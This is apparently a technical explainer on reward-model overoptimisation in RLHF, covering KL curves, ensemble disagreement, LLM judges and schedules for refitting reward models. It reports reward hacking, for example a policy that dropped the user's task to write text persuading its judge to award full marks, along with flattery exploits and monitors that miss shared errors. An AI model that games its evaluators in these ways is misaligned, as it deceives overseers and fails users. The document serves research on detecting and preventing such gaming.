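For best-of-n, the KL follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the base policy's answers that a given answer outscores. For a random answer u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is therefore also the density ratio. The average of log u under this density is −1/n, so

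KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The derivation assumes that answers never tie, and in general the formula is an upper bound, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*. The same density gives 1 + χ² = n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so reweighting 10,000 labelled answers to resemble a best-of-1,000 policy leaves an effective sample size of about 20.

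### The two curves and their peaks

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With the base policy's average set to zero, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Each method has its own fitted constants a and b. Roughly, a describes the early gains and b how quickly they run out. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Substituting these distances into the curves gives the rest of the table.

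| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/2b | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gain in gold score at the peak | a²/4b | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
| Share of that gain at half the peak's KL | 91% | 95% |
| Share of that gain at twice the peak's KL | 83% | 92% |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 × the peak's | 7.4 × the peak's |

The paper plots its coefficients without listing their values, so this example uses a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and to 0.66 with 60,000, about the same gain as choosing among four or five.

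The best-of-n curve is unusually well supported. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold near the start of training. Its exact shape is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies this curve to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The curve fits well, but a quadratic in d fits about equally well.

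Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall in true reward. Suppose true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ² and τ². Each extra point of score then raises the average true reward by σ²/(σ² + τ²), which is always positive. If the variances are equal, the gain is half a point. Gao and colleagues therefore expect that the fall comes mainly from answers leaving the reward model's training distribution, where higher scores no longer go with better answers.

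### Could the peak tell a developer when to refit?

A developer could refit the reward model when the policy's KL reaches the peak, if they know where the peak is. Its location depends on several things.

In the reinforcement learning runs, *a* was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, while *b* fell as the reward model grew, so the peak came later with larger models. The exponential in the formula makes the peak's position very sensitive to *b*. If *a*/*b* is 3, the peak lies at 55 nats, and reducing *b* by 10% moves it to 106. In the best-of-*n* example, the same reduction moves the peak only from 4.0 to 4.9 nats.

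Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 four times made no difference, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. Above 2,000, more data raised gold scores, but the coefficients followed no clean trend, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work identified no explicit law for dataset size. A developer who adds 10,000 labels therefore can't calculate where the new peak will be.

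The choice of optimiser has the largest effect on the KL threshold. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its score began to fall at a higher KL. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. A threshold found with little compute using best-of-n would be much too strict for reinforcement learning.

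Some results are more encouraging for the rule. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL, although only two sizes were tested. Adding a KL penalty to the training objective acted like early stopping. It changed how far the policy moved but not the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers suspected this result was sensitive to their training settings. So a developer who repeatedly trains similar policies with the same reward model and optimiser could plausibly reuse a threshold from an earlier run.

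Finding the peak in true reward for the first time takes many true-reward labels, because the curves are flat at the top. Suppose the true reward of individual answers has a standard deviation equal to the gain at the peak. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing the peak from a policy at twice its KL, at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 530 labels on each policy for best-of-n and about 2,700 on each for reinforcement learning. These labels are on the target policy's own answers, which refitting also requires. Because the top is flat, stopping at half the peak's KL would lose only 5% to 9% of the possible gain, by these curves.

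Anyone who needs accurate scores, and not just a policy that is still improving, has to recalibrate well before the peak, even if the peak is located perfectly. The peak marks the point where more optimisation starts to do harm, but the scores become misleading much earlier. The best-of-n gain at the peak is a·d/2, half the gain extrapolated from the curve's initial slope. If the reward model's own score kept rising at that initial rate, it would show twice the true gain at the peak.

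### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data, where a rare flaw has little effect on measured accuracy. Suppose one in a thousand of the base policy's answers has a defect that makes the reward model score it above all others. About 0.2% of random comparisons include such an answer, so the flaw can lower test accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-1,000 sampling will return a defective answer about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the 1,000 answers has the defect.

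Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models with nearly the same test accuracy can behave very differently once a policy optimises against them. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model from Google, that differed only in the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. At the largest of three sizes, the 25 resulting models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of the models made their rankings diverge further, because the preference data had not determined how the models would score unfamiliar answers.

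Validation loss is still a reasonable way to choose between similar reward models. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss reach similar gold scores under best-of-1,000, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. But validation loss can't establish how far a policy can safely optimise against the chosen model.

### Disagreement as a warning without labels

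If reward models trained on the same data diverge on unfamiliar answers, their disagreement might help detect when a policy has been optimised too far. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models with different random seeds, again using a larger gold model as the standard. The variance of the five scores almost tripled while a policy trained on their average. When they corrupted 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators, the variance started much higher and increased about 2.5-fold.

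A developer can compute this variance at every training step without any new labels. Because the variance starts at different levels on different datasets, a fixed threshold would not carry over between them, so it is probably better to track growth relative to the start of training. The models' scores must also share a zero point, or two models that rank all answers identically could still appear to disagree. The Bradley-Terry loss does not set one, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero.

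The reward itself can also penalise the disagreement. Coste and colleagues either subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average score or used the lowest of the five scores. Neither method led to overoptimisation under best-of-n, even with n = 12,500 and noisy labels, whereas the plain average did. With PPO, both methods still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

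Penalising the variance makes it less useful for monitoring, because once the policy is trained to keep variance low, low variance is no longer independent evidence that the scores are sound. In the noisy runs with the penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%. Gold scores improved too, so better answers explain part of why the rise was so small, but a developer could not have worked out how large a part from the variance alone.

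The more serious limitation is that disagreement reveals only errors the models do not share. If each model's error on an answer is c + uᵢ, where c is common to all the models and uᵢ is particular to model i, then the variance between the models depends only on the uᵢ. Averaging more models shrinks the contribution of the uᵢ but leaves c unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members of an ensemble share a bias, then as the ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the one that is optimal for the biased average.

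Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind. When they trained an assistant on an ensemble of five models from different pretraining runs, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy made them short and removed numbers. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes. The researchers suggest the policy had moved to a region where every model extrapolated wrongly in the same way.

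Varying the pretraining seed helped somewhat. With best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat the base policy's 90% of the time for an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for one that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 85.3% for single models. (The judge here was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, they found more overoptimisation in the reinforcement learning runs.)

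Rising disagreement between the reward models is therefore a good reason to collect labels, but steady disagreement is weak evidence that none are needed. The distance measures from the previous section can detect some of the shifts that disagreement misses. For example, the increase in lists corresponds to a density ratio of about 6, and counting lists would have revealed it even though the reward models all agreed.

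### A stronger judge, still frozen

Since 2022, developers have increasingly used language models as judges, including reasoning models that write out an analysis before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning makes a fixed evaluator safe to optimise against. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models, some with reasoning and some without, to reproduce its scores. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

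Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually overoptimised. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, consistent with 2022 results for reward models, but neither using the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor adding a KL penalty prevented the fall.

Policies trained against certain reasoning judges behaved differently, and their gold scores kept rising. The judges' agreement with the gold judge on held-out answers did not predict which would do this. (The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, multiplied by 100.)

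| Judge used for training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 89.3 | Keep rising |

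The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14B non-reasoning judge did, but policies trained against it received far higher scores from the gold judge. This result depended on training the 4B judge on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and on using enough reasoning effort. Judges trained on shorter reasoning produced weaker policies.

The high gold scores did not reflect good answers. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy and found that the jump occurred because the policy had stopped doing what users asked and was instead producing text designed to persuade a judge that its response deserved full marks. The gold judge gave this text high scores even after several attempts to warn it in its instructions. GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard,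 did the same, and this small model scored 89.6% on creative writing there, ranking above Gemini 2.5.

Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to actively manipulate an evaluator, and warned that their curves might break down once policies could. In the 2026 experiment the gold curve had no peak, so a developer waiting for one would never have refitted the judge. The gold judge shared the smaller judge's weakness, as members of an ensemble can share an error, so its labels would not have helped correct that weakness. The researchers discovered the problem by reading more than a hundred of the policy's outputs themselves, and found the same strategy throughout.

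## Refitting the reward model with fresh labels in rounds

The usual remedy for an outdated reward model is to refit it on answers from the policy it has just trained. Researchers call this iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). One round has four steps:

1. Sample two answers to each of a set of prompts from the current policy.
2. Ask annotators which answer is better.
3. Refit the reward model on the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
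4. Optimise a policy against the refitted model, then return to step 1 with that policy.

After step 3, the calibration set covers the kind of answers the last policy gave, but step 4 moves the policy again. How well the loop works depends on how far the policy moves between refits and on what the developer carries over from earlier rounds.

### How the practice began

The loop became established at Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated on held-out data. When one answer led by Δ points, annotators preferred it with a probability close to σ(Δ). But the model was less accurate when both answers had high scores. They also split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a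 policy against one of them. The two models gave the policy similar scores early in training, but the unused model later gave lower ones. Bai and colleagues blamed a lack of data at high scores, though they noted that two excellent answers are also harder to tell apart.

To solve this, they let crowdworkers talk to the best current policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They updated the policies roughly weekly for about five weeks, which produced 22,000 comparisons on top of 96,000 helpfulness comparisons from earlier models. They deployed several snapshots at once because optimised policies give less varied answers.

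To check that the benefit did not come merely from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the original model, while the other was an even mixture from the original model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is good evidence that labelling better answers helps, but a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds.

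Even the final policies did worse with crowdworkers than the reward model predicted. A significant part of the gap came from the prompts, and fresh labels don't help much with that part because the predictions were made on different conversations from the crowdworkers'. In training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworkers' conversations all the replies came from the models being tested.

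*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes collecting new labels before each round of tuning. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. It used the latest model to generate the answers for labelling, because a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on a new kind of answer. The chat models went through five versions. Up to the third, each trained only on the best answers sampled from its predecessor, and the third version was worse at rhyming. Later versions also trained on the best answers from all earlier rounds, which fixed the problem according to the report, though it gives no figures.

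Neither company published how quickly a reward model went out of date. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, did so for Meta's social chatbots. They refitted a reward model on all the data so far whenever a new batch of comparisons arrived, and tested every version on every batch. These are the accuracies for comparisons that annotators made on existing conversations:

| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
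|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell 15 points on a batch dated less than four weeks later, then fell no further, so a reward model one batch out of date was about as inaccurate as one three batches out of date. Each refit restored accuracy on the new batch with almost no loss of accuracy on the old ones. In live chats, where annotators talked to the policy themselves, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, which is chance. Both the policy and the users' conversations changed between batches, so these figures probably overstate the damage done by training the policy alone.

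### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Companies rarely test several versions of the same loop to see which works best, but Wolf and colleagues did so on a small scale, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of annotators. The policy was Pythia-410M, a small open language model, after supervised fine-tuning on the AlpacaFarm instruction dataset. The reward models had 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in some.

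In each round the current policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint, then optimised the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration, and measured the gold score on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps.

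In the first round, the gold score rose, then collapsed, and was negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. When training restarted from the base policy every round, the gold score stayed positive at high KL in the fourth round, whichever labels the researchers kept. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with every round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

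#### Which labels to keep

The researchers tried training the reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on all comparisons so far, and on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all rounds. Training on all comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The sample did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. Including every instruction exactly once in the sample made little difference.

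By the fourth round the pooled set had 4,000 comparisons, so its advantage may come mainly from its size. Gao and colleagues' single-round experiments suggest this, since reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Newer labels also seem to matter, because the reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than the first-round model, yet its policy held up much better. Wolf and colleagues did not try 4,000 labels on the base policy's answers, a test that would have shown how much of the benefit a developer could get by labelling everything at the start.

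Old labels are also worth keeping if the reward model cannot represent the true reward. In the first section's length example, the straight-line model rewards or penalises length depending on which answers it was fitted on. A developer who kept only the latest labels would push the policy towards long answers, then towards empty ones, and then back again. Pooling old and new labels stops this cycle, although in this example it leaves the policy with no signal.

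Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this kind of feedback in general. The policy's answers become the next round's training data, so the full gradient of the policy's objective has a second term for their effect on the future reward model. Standard training drops that term. They argue that the policy then exploits the reward model's errors, and that refitting on the resulting answers can reinforce those errors. In their tests with small neural networks, this was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward. The theory assumes that each refit has a unique best solution, which large networks generally don't have, so it's more useful for explaining how rounds can fail than for forecasting failure.

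#### Which reward models to use

Old reward models can also carry information forward. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into a single network. With 70 million parameters, none of these clearly beat using the latest model. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. These two methods require running every past model on every answer during training, so pooling seems simpler unless refitting on a growing dataset takes too much compute.

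#### Where to restart the policy

In each round, the policy can restart from the base policy, continue from where the last round ended, or start from weights interpolated between the previous round's starting and final policies. Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable.

When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A run that sampled its labels in the same way but restarted from the base policy improved every round. Interpolation improved on average, especially with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover.

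The exponential tilt helps explain why. Optimising the base policy π on a score r₁ ideally gives π · exp(βr₁), up to a constant. If the next round starts from that policy and penalises distance from it, the ideal result is

π · exp(β(r₁ + r₂)).

The errors in r₁ stay in the exponent no matter how good r₂ is. In the first section's example, the reward model scored bad answers +1 instead of −1, and optimising at β = 5 raised their share from 1% to 60%. Suppose the refitted model is perfect and scores them −1. Continuing from the optimised policy then brings their share back down to 1%, whereas restarting from the base policy reduces it to 0.007%.

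Recovery can be even harder for real policies, because an optimiser can only reinforce answers that the policy still produces. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the loss of variety after prolonged optimisation. But restarting throws away whatever the policy learned correctly and limits how far it can get in any one round.

### What the average score hides

An average can hide the reward model's errors on the highest-scoring answers, which influence training the most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores. They rescaled the reward model's scores and the gold scores to mean zero and variance one, since adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number does not change how a reward function ranks policies. They then computed the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets.

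For example, suppose the gold model gives four answers the rescaled scores −1, −1, 1 and 1, while the reward model gives them −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Both sets of scores have mean zero and variance one, but the gold model rates the third and fourth answers as equally good, while the reward model rates the fourth far above the rest, so optimising against the reward model will favour the fourth.

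The discrepancy fell at first, as the policy's answers became more like those in the reward model's training data. It then rose at high KL in every round, fastest in the first. So the shapes of the two distributions were still diverging late in training, even in rounds where the average scores had become close. This fits the covariate shift account of overoptimisation.

The discrepancy measure also misses some errors. Rescaling removes any error that raises all scores equally, which the average detects, so the two work best together. The measure also compares the two sets of scores without pairing them by answer, so a reward model that ranks every answer in reverse order has a discrepancy of zero if the gold scores are symmetric around their mean. In the fourth round, the discrepancy stayed low when the reward model used only the latest labels, even though pooling labels across rounds gave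 better policies.

To measure the discrepancy, a developer would also need true scores for the policy's answers, and annotators who only compare pairs don't provide them. The discrepancy is therefore more useful for studying the refitting loop than for running it.

Wolf and colleagues also discuss when the loop would converge. A reward model is "performatively stable" if optimising a policy against it and refitting it on that policy's answers returns the same model. This could serve as a stopping rule, since another round is unlikely to help if a refit hardly changes the scores. The theorems that guarantee convergence to such a point require small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's answers, a condition PPO does not generally satisfy.

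### When fresh labels miss the exploit

New labels correct a flaw in the reward model only if they reveal it. If both answers in a pair flatter the user, the pair's label gives almost no information about how much flattery should affect the reward.

This becomes a serious problem once a habit appears in most of the policy's answers. If 95% of its answers flatter, only 9.5% of random pairs contain one flattering and one plain answer, and those are the pairs whose labels bear on the flaw. Pairing each answer with one from a base policy that flatters 1% of the time would raise that share to 94%. Wolf and colleagues took both answers from the current policy. Llama 2's annotators compared answers from two different model variants, which at least makes a contrast more likely.

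*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a case where the original comparisons favoured answers with an unwanted bias. In each of five rounds, the researchers sampled four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, pooled the results with the old data and restarted training from the initial model. The bias grew about as fast in rounds two and three as in round one. It grew more slowly in the fourth and was largely suppressed only in the fifth. By then, nearly all the new pairs contained two biased answers, which diluted the original pairs that favoured the bias. The policy's win rate also rose more slowly in the fifth round.

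Even when new labels directly target a reward model's known exploits, the next policy may find others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) listed the behaviours a policy had used to exploit its reward model, then refitted the model with new training pairs in which the rejected answer showed at least one of these behaviours. The refitted model's accuracy on test data was about the same as before. A new policy trained against it improved for a while on MindEval, an outside benchmark, then got worse as its reward continued to rise. Most of the exploits this policy used were new.

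That was a single refit, and the results of Wolf and colleagues suggest that further rounds would have delayed or reduced the decline. But even if the old exploit disappears, the refitted model may not withstand as much optimisation as the policy will apply.

### Updating after every batch

The alternative to a few large rounds is to refit almost continuously. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared several schedules. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the annotators. Prompts arrived in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt.

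- **Offline:** label only the base policy's answers, fit a reward model once, then optimise.
- **Periodic:** after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, refit the reward model on all the data so far and retrain the policy from the base policy.
- **Online:** update both the reward model and the policy after every batch, without restarting either.

In each cycle of the online version, the current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the simulated annotator compares two randomly chosen answers for each prompt. A gradient step adjusts the reward model to these 64 choices. The policy then takes a step using, for each prompt, the labelled pair and the pair that the updated reward model scores furthest apart. It takes another step on 64 new prompts using only the reward model's scores. With 200,000 labels, this makes 3,125 updates of the reward model, compared with seven or eight under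 the periodic schedule.

Earlier online methods tended to collapse after some number of batches. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse policies. Asghari and colleagues prevented it with what they call an affirmative nudge. For an answer Y compared with Y′, the policy's training signal is

P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε,

where ε is a small positive number. Each pair enters the calculation in both orders. Without ε the two signals cancel, so the update raises the probability of one answer exactly as strongly as it lowers that of the other. With it, the signals add up to 2ε, which gives the policy a slight overall push towards the answers it has sampled.

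The best version also selected which pairs to label. It added 100 small networks to the reward model, each estimating the probability that an annotator would prefer one answer to the other, and picked the pair among the 16 answers for which these estimates varied most. If all the networks estimate 50%, the variance is zero, and a label would probably improve the model little. The variance rises to 0.16 if half estimate 10% and half estimate 90%, and a label would then show which half is wrong. When the prompt asked for the sentiment of a passage, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Like any ensemble, this method cannot detect an error that all the networks share.

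This version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. That tenfold saving was measured against the offline checkpoint with the highest win rate on test prompts, so the baseline was not weak. The paper's thousandfold saving at a million labels is extrapolated from fitted curves. The same simulator provided the labels and judged the final policies, so the experiment could not detect a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator.

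Only part of the saving comes from refitting often. The best version also chose its pairs, used the nudge and trained the policy on the answers with the most extreme scores. The tenfold figure also doesn't compare continuous updates with rounds. At 20,000 labels the periodic version had not finished its first round, so it was still the same as offline training. Over the full 200,000 labels it did much better than offline training, and the researchers say that the benefit grows as the period gets shorter, though this requires training new models more often.

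The online policy never restarts, and the apparent conflict with the results of Wolf and colleagues is probably due to how far each policy moved between refits. Wolf's policy took 6,000 steps against a frozen reward model, long enough to overoptimise badly before any new label arrived, while the online policy took two steps between refits. Continuing from the current policy is probably safe as long as each refit comes before the true reward starts to fall, but restarting becomes important once a refit comes later than that.

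### Refitting when the true reward falls

All the schedules so far were fixed in advance rather than triggered by a measurement. Wolf and colleagues set four rounds of equal length, and Asghari and colleagues set the number of batches between updates.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a trigger for recalibrating the evaluator. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. The evaluator was a copy of the same model with a grading prompt, and a stronger Claude model acted as the expert. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded about 100 of the policy's answers. If its average grade had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, the researchers collected new grades from the expert and used them to rewrite the evaluator's prompt;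 otherwise, training continued.

A check of this kind has a clear advantage over a fixed number of steps, because runs with identical data but different random seeds overoptimised at quite different points. The results with rewritten prompts were modest. For the stories, the policy achieved up to 35% of the improvement that training directly on the expert's grades would have produced, using about a fiftieth as many grades. Nearly all of that improvement came by the first rewrite. For the research plans, the updated prompts did no better than the original one.

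Refitting the evaluator's weights on the expert's written feedback worked much better. Ye and Benton returned to fixed intervals for this. In the story task, using 20,000 grades at the start and 10,000 more every 800 steps recovered the full improvement, while starting with 3,000 and adding 1,500 every 500 steps recovered about 80% of it. The exact interval mattered little within a reasonable range. The kind of evaluator mattered more. When the evaluator was trained only on the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimised it within 200 steps of every refit. An interval that is safe for one evaluator can therefore be far too long for another, even when both learn from the same expert.

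The trigger and the fixed interval were never tested on the same evaluator, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. It does show that checking takes many grades. A hundred grades every 50 steps is two per step, while the refitting schedule that needed the fewest grades for the stories used three per step after the start. At those rates, a developer might as well use the grades for refitting. Ye and Benton kept the grades from their checks for later refits, which offset some of the extra grading, but they still used most of their budget to check for overoptimisation and choose between prompts.

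The trigger also fires only after the policy has started to get worse, and they too found overoptimisation hard to reverse. Returning to the last good checkpoint would limit the lost training to about 50 steps. A slow decline is harder to catch, because a series of small drops could pass every check if each result is compared only with the previous one.

A trigger could react earlier by asking whether the next step is likely to help. Suppose a small training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to how far its score r lies above the average for the prompt. The resulting change in the average true reward h is then

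Δ(average of h) ≈ η · Cov(h, r),

where η is the size of the step and the covariance is over the current policy's answers. For the exponential tilt, this gives the exact slope of the true reward as β increases. The true reward therefore peaks where the covariance reaches zero, and a shrinking covariance would give warning before that.

Ye and Benton tracked the corresponding correlation, which fell during optimisation and fell faster for evaluators that were easier to exploit. Measuring it cleanly took on the order of 1,000 expert grades, and it was an imperfect warning because the expert's grades dropped in some later rounds while the correlation was still positive.

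The cheapest rule uses no new labels. Nie and colleagues track each new chatbot version's win rate, which is how often the reward model rates its answers above the previous version's. They aim for about 60% and never more than 65% in any round, and they treat a large gap between the win rates on user-traffic prompts and internal prompts as a warning. They adopted this rule after their twelfth version failed. Its win rate was 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. In a week-long test, one measure of user engagement was flat and the other fell by 2.9%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again.

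The 65% limit is based on one failure and a few successes, and it uses the reward model's own scores, so it will not catch an exploit that raises those scores only slightly. But it does tie the length of a round to what happens during training. A fair test would compare the policies produced by a fixed schedule, a limit like this one, and a trigger based on expert labels, with the same evaluator and the same total number of labels for each. None of these experiments made that comparison, and none used KL divergence or ensemble disagreement to decide when to refit.

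## Refitting the reward model without new labels

Fresh labels are usually the most expensive part of the schedules in the previous section. Ackermann and colleagues proposed off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), which retrains the reward model using only the old labels and gives more weight to comparisons that resemble the policy's current outputs.

The case for it is the covariate-shift argument from the first section: even with unlimited labels on the base policy's answers, a reward model stays wrong for a policy that has moved. Write L_new(θ) for the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of answers from the current policy. If θ_new minimises this loss and θ_base is the best fit to the base policy's pairs, then by definition

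L_new(θ_base) ≥ L_new(θ_new).

The error carries over to the policy because each training step follows the gradient of the average score. If the scores are wrong for the current answers, the step generally points in the wrong direction.

The inequality leaves open how large the gap between the two losses is, and for a large network it could be small.

### The weight of a pair

To estimate L_new from old pairs, OCRM multiplies each pair's loss by

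w = [π_new(a₁) / π_base(a₁)] · [π_new(a₂) / π_base(a₂)].

This is the product of the two answers' density ratios. The prompt's frequency and the annotator's preference cancel, because neither depends on the policy.

Multiplying two ratios makes the weights much more uneven. In the example with plain, long and flattering answers, a flattering answer had a ratio of 20 and a plain one 0.375. A pair of flattering answers therefore gets a weight of 400, and a pair of plain answers gets 0.14. The effective sample size falls from 18% of n for single answers to 3.4% for pairs. Only one calibration pair in 10,000 contains two flattering answers, so a set of 1,000 pairs has a 90% chance of containing none.

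Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the refitted model's excess loss on the current policy's pairs is at most

4W · R_N + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

Here N is the number of labelled pairs, W the largest possible weight and C the largest possible loss on one pair. R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well this type of model can fit random noise on N pairs. Both terms shrink to zero as N grows, so the weighted fit does approach θ_new. But both also grow in proportion to W. The second term falls only with the square root of N, so offsetting a W of 400 takes 160,000 times as many pairs. (This is a worst-case guarantee, and real data may be kinder.)

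The proof also requires that the base policy could have produced every answer the new policy gives. Language models satisfy this in theory because they assign every possible answer a probability above zero. In practice, an answer that the base policy would produce once in a billion samples is not in the labelled set, so reweighting that set cannot provide information about it.

The straight-line reward model from the first section was calibrated on answers of up to 1,000 words, and the best line through them has a slope of 1. Suppose the policy now writes answers of 500 to 1,000 words. Doubling the weight of the old answers in that range and dropping the shorter ones reduces the slope to 0.5, which fits the true reward better there. But quality rises with length throughout the calibration set, so every weighting of these answers gives a line that slopes upwards. The refitted model therefore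 still rewards length when the policy goes past 1,000 words, where extra length makes answers worse.

### The algorithm and its results

OCRM starts with an ordinary reward model fitted on the base policy's pairs. Each stage then works as follows:

1. Train the policy with PPO on k sampled answers.
2. Compute every old pair's weight under the new policy, and refit the reward model on the weighted pairs.
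3. Move the reference of the KL penalty from the previous policy to the latest one.
4. Reset the optimiser and PPO's value function, a network that predicts the expected reward and serves as a baseline for judging answers.

Step 3 is included because the penalty should keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and after a refit that region should be near the latest policy.

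Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers, with k = 100,000 and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. For each task, the gold model labelled 278,496 pairs from the base policy. The win rate is how often the gold model scored the trained policy's answer higher than the dataset's reference answer. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation.

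| Task and policy | Base policy | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
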